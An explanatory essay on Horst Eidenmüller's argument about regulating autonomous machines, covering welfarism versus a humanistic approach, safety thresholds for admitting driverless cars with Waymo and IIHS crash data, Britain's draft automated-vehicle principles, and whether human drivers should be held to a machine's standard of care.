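# Horst Eidenmüller's "Machine Performance and Human Failure" and the regulation of autonomous machines

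## What does Eidenmüller argue, and on what does the argument rest?

In "Machine Performance and Human Failure", Horst Eidenmüller, who teaches commercial law at the University of Oxford, argues that how the law should treat machines that do a job better than people depends largely on the moral outlook built into a society's law, and that good performance figures alone do not settle the question. His main examples are self-driving cars and medical diagnosis. If the law serves only to raise total welfare, machines that outperform people should replace them, quickly and in many activities. If the law places human beings in a category of their own, legislators may demand far more of a machine than of a person, and judges may excuse in a person what they would not excuse in a machine. Eidenmüller believes that Western law is of the second kind.

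Horst Eidenmüller came to the subject from business law. His University of Oxford profile lists his main fields as contract law, company and bankruptcy law, and out-of-court dispute resolution. His doctoral book, the first entry in his *List of Publications*, was about the possibilities and limits of the economic analysis of law, so he has worked since the 1990s with the welfare economics he criticises.

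An autonomous machine carries out a task, such as driving, without a human controlling it at the time. When it hurts somebody, tort law (the rules on compensation for harm outside contracts) determines who pays. Under fault-based liability, or negligence, people pay only if they fell short of the standard of care, which is the level of caution the law requires. Under strict liability, the injured person need not prove fault. If a car knocks down a cyclist, for example, a negligence claim requires the cyclist to show that the driver was careless, perhaps by speeding or looking at a phone. Under strict liability, a careful driver can still be liable, but a cyclist who sues the manufacturer under product liability must still show that the car was defective.

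The moral terms come from utilitarianism, the theory that the right rule is the one that produces the most total well-being, with everybody's well-being counting equally. Welfare economics grew out of utilitarianism and puts it into practice. Welfare economists put money values on benefits and costs and compare the sums. They count an uncertain harm at its expected cost, which is its probability multiplied by its size, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident costing £50,000 counts as £50. On this comparison, they would prefer a driverless car if its expected cost on the same road were £49. Welfarism is the view that only a rule's effects on welfare should count in judging it.

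### From robot persons to machine performance

Eidenmüller's argument began with a different question, whether the law should treat a smart robot as a person. He asked it in his inaugural lecture at Oxford on 9 June 2016, which he turned into the article *The Rise of Robots and the Law of Humans* (2017). Both people and companies have legal personality, which is the capacity to own property, make contracts and be sued in one's own name.

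Eidenmüller defended five theses. First, regulators have to write rules for particular robots in particular settings, because the effects differ so much. Driverless cars, for example, could reduce deaths and give disabled and elderly people more mobility, but they threaten the jobs of taxi drivers and expose whole networks of cars to cyber attack. Second, existing legal categories are adequate with some refinement, which he tried to show by working out who should pay for accidents. Third, robot law depends on what he called the "deep normative structure" of a society. Fourth, a utilitarian society should soon make smart robots legal persons. Fifth, the case against doing so rests on what thinking is and what it means to be human.

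In *Robots' Legal Personality*, an Oxford Law Blogs post of March 2017, Eidenmüller defined a society's deep normative structure as the "shared value judgments and conceptions that shape the social fabric". This structure may be utilitarian, or it may follow Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century philosopher who held that nobody may treat a person merely as a means. Eidenmüller thought there was a respectable utilitarian case for making robots legal persons. Smart cars act much as humans would in their place, and companies are already legal persons. People also respond to humanlike robots as they do to people, so protecting robots might discourage cruelty to humans. A court could even punish a car by detaining or destroying it. Police have already detained a robot, as Eidenmüller recalls in the 2017 article. It was part of a Swiss art installation, and Swiss police held it for three months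 after it bought ecstasy and a fake Hungarian passport on the dark web.

In November 2018 Eidenmüller turned from the legal personality of machines to their performance. His post on the Oxford Law Blogs, *Machine Performance and Human Failure*, starts from machines that already outperform people in many uses. It then discusses their admission to practice (the legal decision to let them operate among people), how their performance affects the care that the law demands of humans, and liability for accidents. A five-page printed version came out in a 2019 collection. The full article, which has the same title, grew out of a draft of 3 July 2019 and runs to twenty-five pages in the *Journal of Business & Technology Law* (2019). Eidenmüller reprinted it as chapter 3 of *Law by Algorithm* (2021), a book with Gerhard Wagner, a private-law scholar in Berlin. In the introduction, they explain that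 they updated the sources of the reprinted articles but made no changes of substance, so the chapter is evidence of what Eidenmüller thought in 2019.

The full article adds distributive justice, meaning fairness in how gains and losses are shared, and draws its examples from contract law as well as tort. Eidenmüller had already touched on distribution at the end of the 2017 article, where he called access to AI a source of power and wondered whether everyone should have certain smart technologies at low cost. But he built no argument on distribution in the 2018 post.

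In the Oxford Law Blogs post, Eidenmüller concedes that his contrast between humans and fully autonomous machines may be "unrealistically binary", since semi-autonomous machines might dominate the near future. He uses it because extreme cases show the basic policy choices more clearly. The concession matters because Armour and Eidenmüller (2020), in *Self-Driving Corporations?*, an essay on company law, describe the AI of their day as mostly assisting and augmenting human decisions. The contrast suits a car with nobody at the wheel, but it suits medical diagnosis less well, because a doctor may read the machine's finding and then decide, which makes it hard to separate the machine's performance from the doctor's.

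### The two claims of 2019

Eidenmüller begins his case against welfarism by conceding that welfare economics is a good language for weighing the opportunities and risks of a new technology, and that legal doctrine on risk and responsibility already reflects it. A judge who considers whether a precaution was worth taking, for example, is doing welfare economics on a small scale.

Eidenmüller argues that a purely welfarist society will drift towards giving autonomous systems a "super-prominent role". On his account, such a society would choose between human drivers and machines only by comparing the costs of their accidents. It would therefore favour machines once they performed even slightly better, and would then apply the same reasoning to other activities. He thinks this outlook is mistaken because it assumes more than the welfarist calculation can deliver and ignores the categorical distinction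 that Western legal systems draw between machines and humans.

Eidenmüller also argues that lawmakers who take the deep normative structure of Western law seriously will instead keep to the categorical difference. He calls the result a humanistic approach. It allows for human weakness and failure, protects people, and includes fundamental human rights and some degree of distributive justice. Legislators may still pursue welfare within these limits, which are stricter in some jurisdictions than in others.

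Eidenmüller's appeal to the deep normative structure of Western societies describes what their law assumes, but it does not show that those assumptions are right. He has a separate argument for that, since he also holds that utilitarianism fails as a philosophy. A lawyer who wants only to keep new rules consistent with old ones can ignore that argument and rely on the description of Western law. But Western law also contains welfare-economic reasoning. Eidenmüller himself says that welfare economics belongs in the law of risk, and his 2018 post adds that new technology already influences the care that the law demands in medicine, on an implicitly welfare-economic basis. An appeal to the structure of Western law therefore cannot show by itself which approach should win when the two conflict, and the humanistic approach needs further reasons for ranking rights and fairness above welfare.

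In the 2017 article Eidenmüller predicted that utilitarian states would pass laws friendlier to robots, partly to attract investment, and that other states would come under pressure to follow. A country that holds machines to higher demands may therefore lose investment, and it would have to value the humanistic limits enough to accept that loss.

### Can everything of value go into the sum?

Eidenmüller objects to the utilitarian calculation itself because a complete one would have to include goods that have no price, such as the pleasure people take in driving. Nobody knows how much these goods are worth, so the result is indeterminate and a regulator cannot derive a rule from it. Economists make the calculation workable by counting only what they can express in money, which leaves such goods out.

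This is a fair criticism of anyone who counts only accident costs. It is a weaker criticism of welfarism itself, because a welfarist can include the pleasure of driving in the sum. The comfort of privacy, the freedom to drive as one likes and the unease of living among machines then belong there too, even if they are hard to estimate. Someone who follows the humanistic approach has to weigh the same goods against each other without a common unit.

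Rights are harder to fit into the argument. Eidenmüller takes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin the idea that rights are "trumps", which an individual can assert against a majority even when the majority would gain more than the individual loses. Self-driving cars might affect two such rights, privacy and liberty. Their makers need masses of personal data to train the systems, and the cars keep collecting more. Human drivers would also have to adapt to machines, which Eidenmüller considers very different from giving way to the liberty of another human.

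A welfarist will count losses of privacy and liberty as harms, perhaps very large ones, but larger benefits could still outweigh them. Dworkin's idea of rights as trumps is supposed to prevent that, so better measurement would not resolve the disagreement. The objection may not prove much about autonomous cars, however. Eidenmüller himself calls it debatable whether admitting them to the road raises a question of fundamental rights at all. Even if rights are trumps, a right to bodily safety would favor the safer machine, since careless human drivers kill pedestrians.

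Looking only at total welfare also ignores how gains and losses are distributed. Suppose driverless taxis bring their owner gains worth 100 and cost the drivers they replace 60. The total rises by 40, so someone who looks only at totals will approve. Eidenmüller and Wagner raise a similar worry throughout their book, that technology may massively increase welfare while sophisticated firms, above all the large technology companies, take the gains at the expense of consumers. They write mainly about contracts and the handling of disputes, but the same reasoning applies to cars.

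A welfarist can reply to the complaint about distribution in two ways. Money usually does more for the well-being of people who have little of it, so the drivers' loss of 60 may outweigh the owner's gain of 100 even for a strict utilitarian. Alternatively, the government can let the machines in and compensate the drivers out of taxes. Both replies work in principle, but in practice somebody has to pay the compensation, and economists often treat a policy as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers, even if they don't. The complaint is therefore an objection to cost-benefit analysis in its usual form, but a more careful welfarist can accept it. Only the objection from rights cannot be included in the welfare calculation, and it presupposes that people have a standing that machines lack.

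### What separates people from machines?

In 2017 Eidenmüller argued that humans and machines differ partly because machines cannot think, and he was sure they never would. He adopted the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's view that thinking requires taking part in a life and a culture, as well as know-how and common sense that nobody can write down as rules. He also drew on John Searle's distinction between syntax and semantics, arguing that a computer manipulates symbols according to their form without grasping their meaning. A robot can therefore conform to a rule but cannot follow one, because following a rule requires understanding it.

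Progress in AI weakens Dreyfus's argument more than Searle's. Dreyfus's argument is in part a prediction about performance, since it implies that machines should fail wherever nobody can write the rules. Machine learning undermines it, because a learning system picks up patterns from examples and needs no written rules. A year later, Eidenmüller himself started from the premise that machines had overtaken people in many uses. Searle's argument contains no prediction about performance, so no improvement can refute it. For the same reason, it has little bearing on road safety, since a car that brakes in time protects a pedestrian whether or not it understands what a pedestrian is. The argument matters more for legal personality, the purpose for which Eidenmüller used it, because bearing duties plausibly involves understanding them.

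He also argued in 2017 that laws express what people believe is central to being human, and that letting machines own property and make contracts would "dehumanize" humans. As he intended, this argument applies however well machines perform, even if they become smarter than people. But it is unlikely to persuade anyone who does not already think of law as reserved for humans. Companies own property and make contracts without obvious damage to human dignity. Eidenmüller answers that companies always act through human beings, but he adds "at least for the time being", so his answer may not always hold. By 2021 he was also less content with law made only for humans. He and Wagner blame its focus on humans for the neglect of animals, the environment and future generations.

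In his 2018 Oxford Law Blogs post, Eidenmüller distinguishes machines from humans on two grounds, rights and choice. Machines do not enjoy rights as humans do, "at least not yet". And people are necessarily surrounded by other people, but machines are present only because humans decide to admit them. He does not rely there on the claim that machines cannot think.

The remark about rights describes the present law, which a parliament can change. Eidenmüller and Wagner report that in February 2017 the European Parliament called on the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons". Machines' lack of rights may explain why a court today treats a car differently from its passenger, but it is no reason to keep the law as it is.

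The point about choice is stronger, because humans still decide whether to allow a machine into traffic, however well it drives. People who impose a new risk on others owe them a justification that nobody owes merely for existing. But human driving also depends on a public decision, since people need a licence to drive. Refusing to allow a safer machine is a decision too, and people are harmed as a result. The argument from choice can justify placing the burden of proof on the machine's makers, but a regulator can't use it to decide how much proof to require.

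*Just Strict Liability*, an article in the *Cardozo Law Review*, offers another argument that does not depend on accident figures. It treats tort law as governing relations between members of a community who owe one another care. On this view, people who delegate that care to a machine that cannot perceive or act as a human give up on authentic care, and they wrong anyone the machine injures, even if delegating was reasonable. This would justify a separate rule for machines at almost any level of safety. But the argument relies on a demanding idea of what road users owe each other. Most pedestrians presumably want the car to avoid hitting them and do not much mind whether authentic care is involved.

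Eidenmüller made human weakness part of the humanistic approach in 2019, and it is the part that progress in AI affects least. People tire, misjudge and panic, and they can lose a livelihood or a life, however good machines become. But an appeal to humanity needs definite content, because companies and politicians easily co-opt humanist language, as Blaszczyk (2025) warns in *Confronting Empty Humanism in AI Policy*. Human weakness also supports leniency towards people more directly than it supports strictness towards machines. The fact that a tired driver deserves some allowance does little to help a regulator decide how safe a driverless car has to be.

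## How safe must a machine be before it is allowed on the road?

The first legal question in Eidenmüller's 2018 Oxford Law Blogs post is when a machine is safe enough to be allowed into use. He mentions a debate over whether driverless cars should be 10%, 90% or even 99.9% safer than human drivers before they may use the roads. He replies that nobody can sensibly choose a figure without first choosing a moral standard, and he starts with utilitarianism. A simple utilitarian would admit a car that is only marginally safer than a human driver, since every journey it takes over lowers the expected number of deaths. The same reasoning seems to imply that once machines are safer, the state should forbid people to drive, because letting them continue would lead to more deaths.

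Eidenmüller considers this calculation too simple because it leaves out the joy of driving, which in his view makes the result indeterminate. People may also enjoy driving less when driverless cars surround them.

### What is the joy of driving worth?

The welfare calculation is less indeterminate than Eidenmüller suggests. Suppose a country has one million drivers, who cause 100 deaths a year, and machines doing all the same driving would cause 90. Banning human driving would save ten lives a year. If the government values a life at $10 million, that benefit is worth $100 million, or $100 per driver. The ban therefore fails the welfare test if each driver values driving at more than $100 a year. A regulator only needs to know whether driving is worth more than that to people, not exactly how much, and for most keen drivers it surely is.

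Eidenmüller also uses the joy of driving to cast doubt on admitting driverless cars. The objection works well against a ban on human driving, but it is much weaker against admission, because people who love driving can carry on after their neighbours have switched. They lose only whatever pleasure the new traffic spoils. Suppose half the drivers switch, which saves five lives a year, worth $50 million. For admission to do more harm than good, the 500,000 people still driving would each have to lose more than $100 worth of pleasure a year from having machines around them. This ignores what the other half gain, such as free time on the way to work.

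This argument also gets weaker as machines improve. If they caused 20 deaths a year instead of 90, a ban on human driving would save 80 lives, and each driver would have to value driving at more than $800 a year to outweigh that benefit. Anyone who wants human driving to stay legal once machines are very good will eventually need an argument based on liberty.

Eidenmüller worries about drivers' freedom to choose how they drive and about the personal data that driverless cars collect, but neither concern helps to set a safety threshold. A car that is 90% safer than a human driver may collect just as much data as one that is 10% safer, so the remedy for lost privacy is a rule about data. Drivers' freedom is a reason to let people keep driving, regardless of the machines' accident record.

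### What does waiting cost?

Eidenmüller's main argument starts from the categorical difference between people and machines. A society that accepts this difference, he argues, is being "completely rational and consistent" when it sets machines a stricter test before they may endanger people's lives. He concludes that there is nothing wrong with demanding that machines be much safer than people.

If that demand leads the invented country to turn away the first machine and wait five years for a better one, it loses up to 50 lives that the first machine would have saved. The number would reach 50 only if machines had replaced all human drivers at once. If they had taken over a tenth of the driving, it would be five.

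A year before Eidenmüller's post, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, estimated how many lives the United States would lose by waiting for safer autonomous cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes their model of road deaths, which they ran for 500 possible futures. In one future, Americans could buy cars in 2020 that were 10% safer than the average driver. The cars improved to about 90% safer by 2035 and covered 80% of all miles after forty years. In another, regulators held the cars back until 2040, when they were nearly perfect, and they reached the same share of miles in thirty years. By 2070 the early cars had saved 1.1 million lives and the late ones 580,000. Early introduction saved more lives over the long term in every future they modeled.

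The result depends on the assumption that the cars learn by driving on public roads, so a country that waits also gets the very safe car later. Contrary to the scenario, no such car went on sale in 2020, and the driverless cars that did arrive mostly belong to taxi fleets, which a regulator can restrict far more easily than millions of private cars. RAND discloses that Kalra's husband had co-founded a company developing autonomous vehicles and had worked on Google's driverless cars, but says that neither he nor the companies influenced the report.

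Kalra herself thought the right threshold probably lay somewhere between beating the average driver and near perfection. She did not want regulators to admit cars at the lower end of that range, because a backlash after one crash could halt the whole industry. Something similar has happened to individual companies. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) recall in *Rise of the machines* that two crashes damaged public confidence and shut down driverless programmes. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

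Suppose that in the invented country the better machine will cause only 50 deaths a year and is due in five years. Admitting the first machine now saves up to 50 lives over those five years. If a scandal then keeps all machines off the road for a year, 100 people die that year instead of 50, which cancels the entire gain. So a utilitarian who sees no categorical difference between humans and machines can also have good reason to require more than a marginal improvement.

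### Can the categorical difference justify avoidable deaths?

Eidenmüller needs a reason for asking more of machines that would hold even if the public stayed calm. He is right that a society which sets humans apart can consistently do so, but a consistent policy can still cause deaths for no good reason. Whatever the categorical difference between human and machine drivers, the people who die because the state turned away a safer machine are human too. If the approach is meant to protect humans, he has to explain why these deaths are justified.

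There are also less flattering explanations of why people ask more of machines. The University of Oxford's *Autonomous Vehicles*, a short essay on a computer science website, notes that the British eyesight test requires would-be drivers to read a licence plate at a set distance, usually while standing on the pavement. It says there ought to be an outcry if anyone tested a driverless car that way. The essay suggests that people accept lax tests for human drivers because they want to drive, and strict tests would rule out too many of them. It adds that the deaths a safety measure fails to prevent are visible, while the people it saves are only statistics. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of American state road safety offices, similarly objects in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while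 quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

The best reply open to Eidenmüller starts from his remark that machines are on the road only because humans decided to admit them. A state that licenses a machine chooses to impose the machine's risks, which may fall on different people than the risks of human driving do. Suppose that human drivers kill 80 car occupants and 20 cyclists a year, and that machines would kill 60 occupants and 30 cyclists. Total deaths fall from 100 to 90, but ten more cyclists die. A legislator who believes every cyclist has rights can refuse to trade cyclists' lives for occupants' lives, and can insist that machines be safe enough that nobody's risk goes up.

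This is a respectable reason for a large margin, and it does not depend on distaste for machines. But it no longer applies once a machine is safer for every group of road users. Keeping that machine off the road protects nobody, and Eidenmüller would have to explain why the categorical difference still justifies the delay when people die in the meantime.

German practice also casts doubt on his claim that a society's deep normative structure determines the threshold. Germany's constitution opens with human dignity, so its law should be a good example of a Kantian structure. Yet the German ethics code for automated driving, quoted by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, allows licensing only if the systems can be expected to bring "at least a diminution in harm". A regulator could require more than this minimum, but it is much closer to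 the simple welfarist's threshold than to "much safer".

### How safe are driverless cars now?

Most of the evidence concerns the robotaxi company Waymo, because other operators publish little or nothing about their mileage. Waymo reports that by June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares their crashes with those of all human drivers on ordinary streets in the same areas, giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It found 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The 95% figure is based on only about three crashes, where average drivers would have had about 58.

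The reduction varies a good deal with the type of crash:

| Type of injury crash | Expected from average human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |

In these figures, injuries from crashes with cyclists and pedestrians fell about as much as injuries overall, or more. That is reassuring for anyone who fears that machines might save car occupants at the expense of cyclists.

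Waymo's method comes from peer-reviewed papers, one of which covered 56.7 million miles, but the company's own researchers wrote them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, has therefore made its own comparison. Crash counts are hard to compare because until June 2025 companies had to report even trivial scrapes to the federal regulator, while ordinary drivers leave many real crashes unreported. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the companies' descriptions of each incident and counted only crashes that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found 64 in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024. Human drivers in the same places had 900,509 police-reported crashes in about 222 billion miles, according to Collision Repair Mag, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower.

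*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) gives an 81% reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the cars had driven only about 555,000 miles there. The institute also found that Waymo's cars hit other vehicles from behind 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. That probably explains the weak result for rear-end crashes in the table.

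Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, instead compared the mix of crash types, a method that needs no mileage data and so covers every company that files federal reports. Single-vehicle crashes, and crashes in which one car turns across another's path, made up a much smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. This comparison can't show whether driverless cars crash less often. Jang also found that about half of the driverless cars that crashed had nobody in them, and that these empty cars accounted for about 42% of the apparent difference in how often a crash led to an injury. An empty car has no occupants to injure, which is a real benefit, but it doesn't prove that the car drives well. Waymo responds that airbags, which deploy whether or not anyone is inside, also deployed 82% less often in its crashes.

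All these comparisons are with human drivers in general, including drunk and distracted ones. Waymo says that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover, so it cannot calculate a crash rate for them. It does cite a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re that compared its cars with newer human-driven ones. Over about 25 million miles, Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims. The company has not driven enough miles to draw conclusions about deaths alone, and it excludes motorways from its figures because it has driven too few miles on them.

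Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that California barred Waymo from its freeways, effective 11 November 2026. Three of Waymo's cars had entered a stretch of Highway 101 closed for construction, and another had tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. Waymo stressed that nobody was hurt at the construction site. Later that month, it recalled all 4,488 of its cars for entering closed freeway lanes and failing to stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

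The federal regulator is also investigating whether an earlier recall kept Waymo's cars from passing school buses that had stopped for children. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* notes that most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo installed the corrected software, although the company had reported no collisions at the time of the recall.

These failures may not show up in a crash rate. Waymo's cars all run on much the same software, so a mistake by one is likely to recur in the others. Restricting the fleet is therefore more like suspending one bad driver's licence than banning a whole population from the road. The ban can look like the stricter treatment of machines that Eidenmüller defends, since California would not close its freeways to human drivers if a few of them ignored the cones, but the shared software is a simpler reason for it. It is unknown whether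 the ban makes Californians safer, because some passengers will now travel the same freeways with human drivers.

On city streets, the self-driving cars with the best safety record may already be "much safer" than the average driver. If so, a welfarist and a follower of Eidenmüller can both allow them on the road, and their disagreement shifts to whether people should still be allowed to drive.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

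Britain has chosen a different comparison. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself "safely", meaning to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally", meaning with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic rules. The Transport Secretary must publish safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and British roads safer than they would be without these vehicles.

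The government published its draft principles in the consultation paper *Automated vehicles* in June 2026. They set the minimum at the level of a careful and competent driver, which is higher than that of an average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. The government considered a higher standard but rejected it because nobody had defined one and it would go beyond a planned United Nations regulation that uses the same benchmark. A higher standard would also probably delay cars that might save lives, which is the argument Kalra and Groves make.

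The paper also draws on research into what the public wants. The Department for Transport held six workshops and published the findings as *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*. Participants gave moderate support to the careful and competent standard, and supported it more when they understood that it was higher than average. They mostly described good driving in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and choosing a suitable speed, and seldom in terms of statistics. One suggestion was to use the advanced driving test as the benchmark. In a separate survey by the consultancy DG Cities, many respondents did not treat safety as a priority, but a standard above careful and competent could still have significantly raised support for the cars. This evidence does not show how many times better than people the public wants machines to be, but it suggests that a demanding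 standard might be worth some delay if it persuades more people to use the cars.

The draft contains no numerical target either. The government argues that trials in Britain will be too small to prove a given reduction in collisions, and that collision figures arrive too late to help decide whether to authorise a car. Officials would instead assess a car's behaviour against ten principles, which include obeying temporary restrictions such as roadworks and responding safely to instructions from the emergency services. Waymo's recent problems in California concern both of these requirements, so a British regulator could object to them even if the company's crash rate were excellent.

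This test reflects only part of Eidenmüller's position. Britain measures machines against a human standard and does not require them to be much safer than a good driver. The worry about harmful delay is welfarist, and so is the aim of safer roads overall. But under another draft principle, the cars should avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users, so a car that saved lives overall by endangering cyclists could fail. Britain is also stricter with machines in one sense, because many people who fall short of the human standard keep their licences, while a machine must meet it before it may drive at all.

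The rules are still in draft. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, expects the principles to go before Parliament in 2027. Under the draft, companies that rely on comparisons with human drivers should use data on British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding, or on people sufficiently like them. The American studies compare Waymo with all drivers, so even its best figures would not show whether it meets the draft standard.

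## Should people be held to the machine's standard of care?

Eidenmüller's second legal question is whether human drivers should be held to a driverless car's standard once such cars are allowed on the road. Suppose a child runs into the road and a human driver brakes as fast as any person could but still hits the child. A court applying negligence law will ask what a reasonable person would have done, so the driver will probably owe nothing, even though a driverless car might have stopped in time.

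Doing a job oneself could count as negligence if a machine can do the whole job more safely, because the standard of care rises with technology. Courts begin to expect a precaution when it becomes cheap and effective, and letting the machine do the job may be such a precaution.

Eidenmüller argues in his Oxford Law Blogs post that a welfare economist must welcome holding people to the machine's standard of care. If the goal is to maximise net welfare, liability law should encourage people to replace less safe conduct with safer conduct, even when that means replacing themselves with machines. Eidenmüller himself objects that a common standard treats humans and machines as though they were the same "thing".

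Eidenmüller also objects that if machines become superhuman and courts demand the same ability from people, people will eventually be "shut off" from activities central to daily life, such as driving a car or going out for a walk. Even without a ban, people would give these up because they could not afford to pay for every accident that a machine would have avoided. A doctor who diagnoses without a machine might come under the same pressure.

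In medicine, Eidenmüller accepts a rising standard as long as the effects on human activity are fairly limited. Costly equipment makes a procedure safer but more expensive, so demand falls, and "fewer doctors will treat fewer patients, but they will treat them better". His second objection is therefore a matter of degree, and he needs to say how much human activity liability may displace. He says only that many people would start to feel uncomfortable once liability shut them out of ordinary life, which gives a judge little guidance.

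### Can it be negligent to drive at all?

The welfarist account of negligence has a well-known formula, which the American judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose while its attendant was away. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of the loss.

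Suppose a careful driver has a 1 in 10,000 chance of crashing in a given year, and a crash would cost €1,000,000. Her expected loss is €100 a year. A machine driving the same miles has a 1 in 100,000 chance of crashing, so its expected loss is €10 a year. Switching to the machine therefore saves €90 a year. If switching costs her €50 a year, the burden is smaller than the saving, and her decision to drive is negligent however well she drives.

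Now suppose that she enjoys driving and would pay €60 a year to keep doing it. Losing that pleasure raises the burden to €110. This is more than €90, so she may drive without being negligent. The same is true whenever her pleasure is worth more than €40 a year.

Better machines barely affect this. Even a perfect machine would save €100 a year instead of €90, which is still less than her burden of €110. The saving can never exceed the harm her own driving causes, and better machines don't increase that harm. A fall in the price of switching matters more. If switching became free, she would be negligent unless driving was worth at least €90 a year to her, or €100 if the machine was perfect.

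The case for holding people liable for walking is even weaker. Suppose a pedestrian has a 1 in 10 million chance each year of causing an equally costly accident, perhaps by stepping out in front of a cyclist. The expected loss is ten cents, and going outside is worth more than that to almost anyone. A court that applied the formula properly would not hold pedestrians liable just for walking, so welfarism does not support Eidenmüller's conclusion, at least in this case.

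His worry is more convincing if courts misapply the formula. A judge can look up the price of a driverless taxi but can't easily verify how much a driver enjoys driving, and the driver has reason to exaggerate. Judges who distrust such claims may leave enjoyment out, and then the formula favours the machine too often. The worry is also more convincing if courts drop the balancing and ask only whether a machine would have avoided the accident.

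### Abbott's reasonable computer

Abbott (2018) defends that last rule in *The Reasonable Computer*. He proposes that once computers are safer than people and can practically replace them, courts should judge people by what a computer would have done. He imagines someone driving at 40 miles per hour on a dry road when a child runs out 150 feet ahead. The same model of car, driven by software, would have stopped in about 100 feet. Under this rule, the driver who hits the child is liable, even if no human could have reacted quickly enough. At that speed a car covers almost 60 feet every second, so a short delay before braking can determine whether the driver is liable.

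Abbott would require the injured person to show that a computer could have done the task and that the defendant could practicably have used one. The machine standard would not apply if no suitable machine existed, if the defendant could not get one, if it cost too much, or if there was an overriding reason to keep a human in charge, such as a regulation requiring one. Ordinary drivers, for example, would not be held to the standard of a perfectly safe car that cost $1 million. But the standard would apply to people who could use a machine and preferred not to.

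Abbott would instead let those people go on driving at their own risk and have them pay when they cause an accident that a computer would have avoided. He prefers this to a ban, at least for now, because human driving may have benefits such as freedom and autonomy, and those who value them most can decide to bear the cost.

He also considers a less radical rule, under which a reasonable person would use a self-driving car, so the driver's mistake is driving at all. The Hand formula worked this way in the example above. Abbott rejects this rule because machines are not better at everything. Suppose a self-driving car is ten times safer than a person overall but only half as safe on ice. A careful driver hits a patch of black ice and crashes. Under this rule she is liable because she chose to drive, even though the machine would probably have crashed too. She would not be liable if the court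 instead compared what she did on the ice with what the machine would have done there.

This seems right but incomplete, because the comparison needs a particular machine. In discussing how to judge machines themselves, Abbott mentions the customary, the average and the safest technology as possible benchmarks, but doesn't settle on one. If courts held people to the safest, a driver could become liable for a kind of accident because one company had released better software the week before.

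Abbott's best argument is that negligence law already holds some people to a standard they may be unable to meet. In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), an English court held a man of limited intelligence to ordinary prudence rather than to his own judgement. In *Roberts v. Ring* (1919), a Minnesota court held a 77-year-old man with poor sight and hearing liable for running over a seven-year-old boy, since a reasonable driver could have stopped. Abbott also borrows the American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes's point that a "hasty and awkward" man troubles his neighbours as much as a guilty one, since all human drivers will be hasty and awkward by comparison once machines drive better than everybody.

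This is especially awkward for Eidenmüller, because he relies on what Western law already assumes. That law may allow for human weakness, but it has made rather little allowance for drivers.

He can reply that the ordinary driver is still human. When a court tells a bad driver to do better, it asks for something that most people manage and that the bad driver can expect from them in return. Nobody can react as fast as a machine. If a court calls a driver negligent for reacting more slowly, it isn't identifying anything she did wrong, and she can learn from the judgment only that she shouldn't have driven.

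Contract law offers some support for this reply, since it protects people from ordinary lapses without measuring them against ideal reasoners. In the European Union, for example, most consumers who buy goods online can cancel within 14 days without giving a reason. No legislator has proposed withdrawing that right on the grounds that software can compare offers more carefully. But the trader who bears the cost of a return has chosen to do business with consumers and can include that cost in the price, whereas the child in front of the car has not chosen to bear the risk of a driver's lapse.

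### What does the injured person get?

If the driver is not at fault, the injured person may get nothing. CMS's *UKJT consultation*, a law firm's summary of English law on harm from AI, gives the general rule that without negligence or a promised result, "losses usually lie where they fall". In the invented case, the driver who would pay €60 for the pleasure of driving is not negligent, so if she has her one crash in 10,000 years and hits a cyclist, he bears the €1,000,000 loss.

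Abbott argues that this would be more unfair than making a blameless driver pay, since it doesn't matter to the victim whether a person or a computer ran him over. A follower of the humanistic approach should take this argument seriously, because the cyclist is as human as the driver and has lost more, and any leniency towards the driver's weakness reduces the cyclist's compensation.

Lawmakers can avoid the choice by imposing strict liability on human drivers and requiring insurance. Drivers would then pay for the harm they cause whether or not they were at fault, and courts would call them negligent only if they drove badly by human standards. Abbott's standard comes close to this, since he says it would make people "essentially strictly liable".

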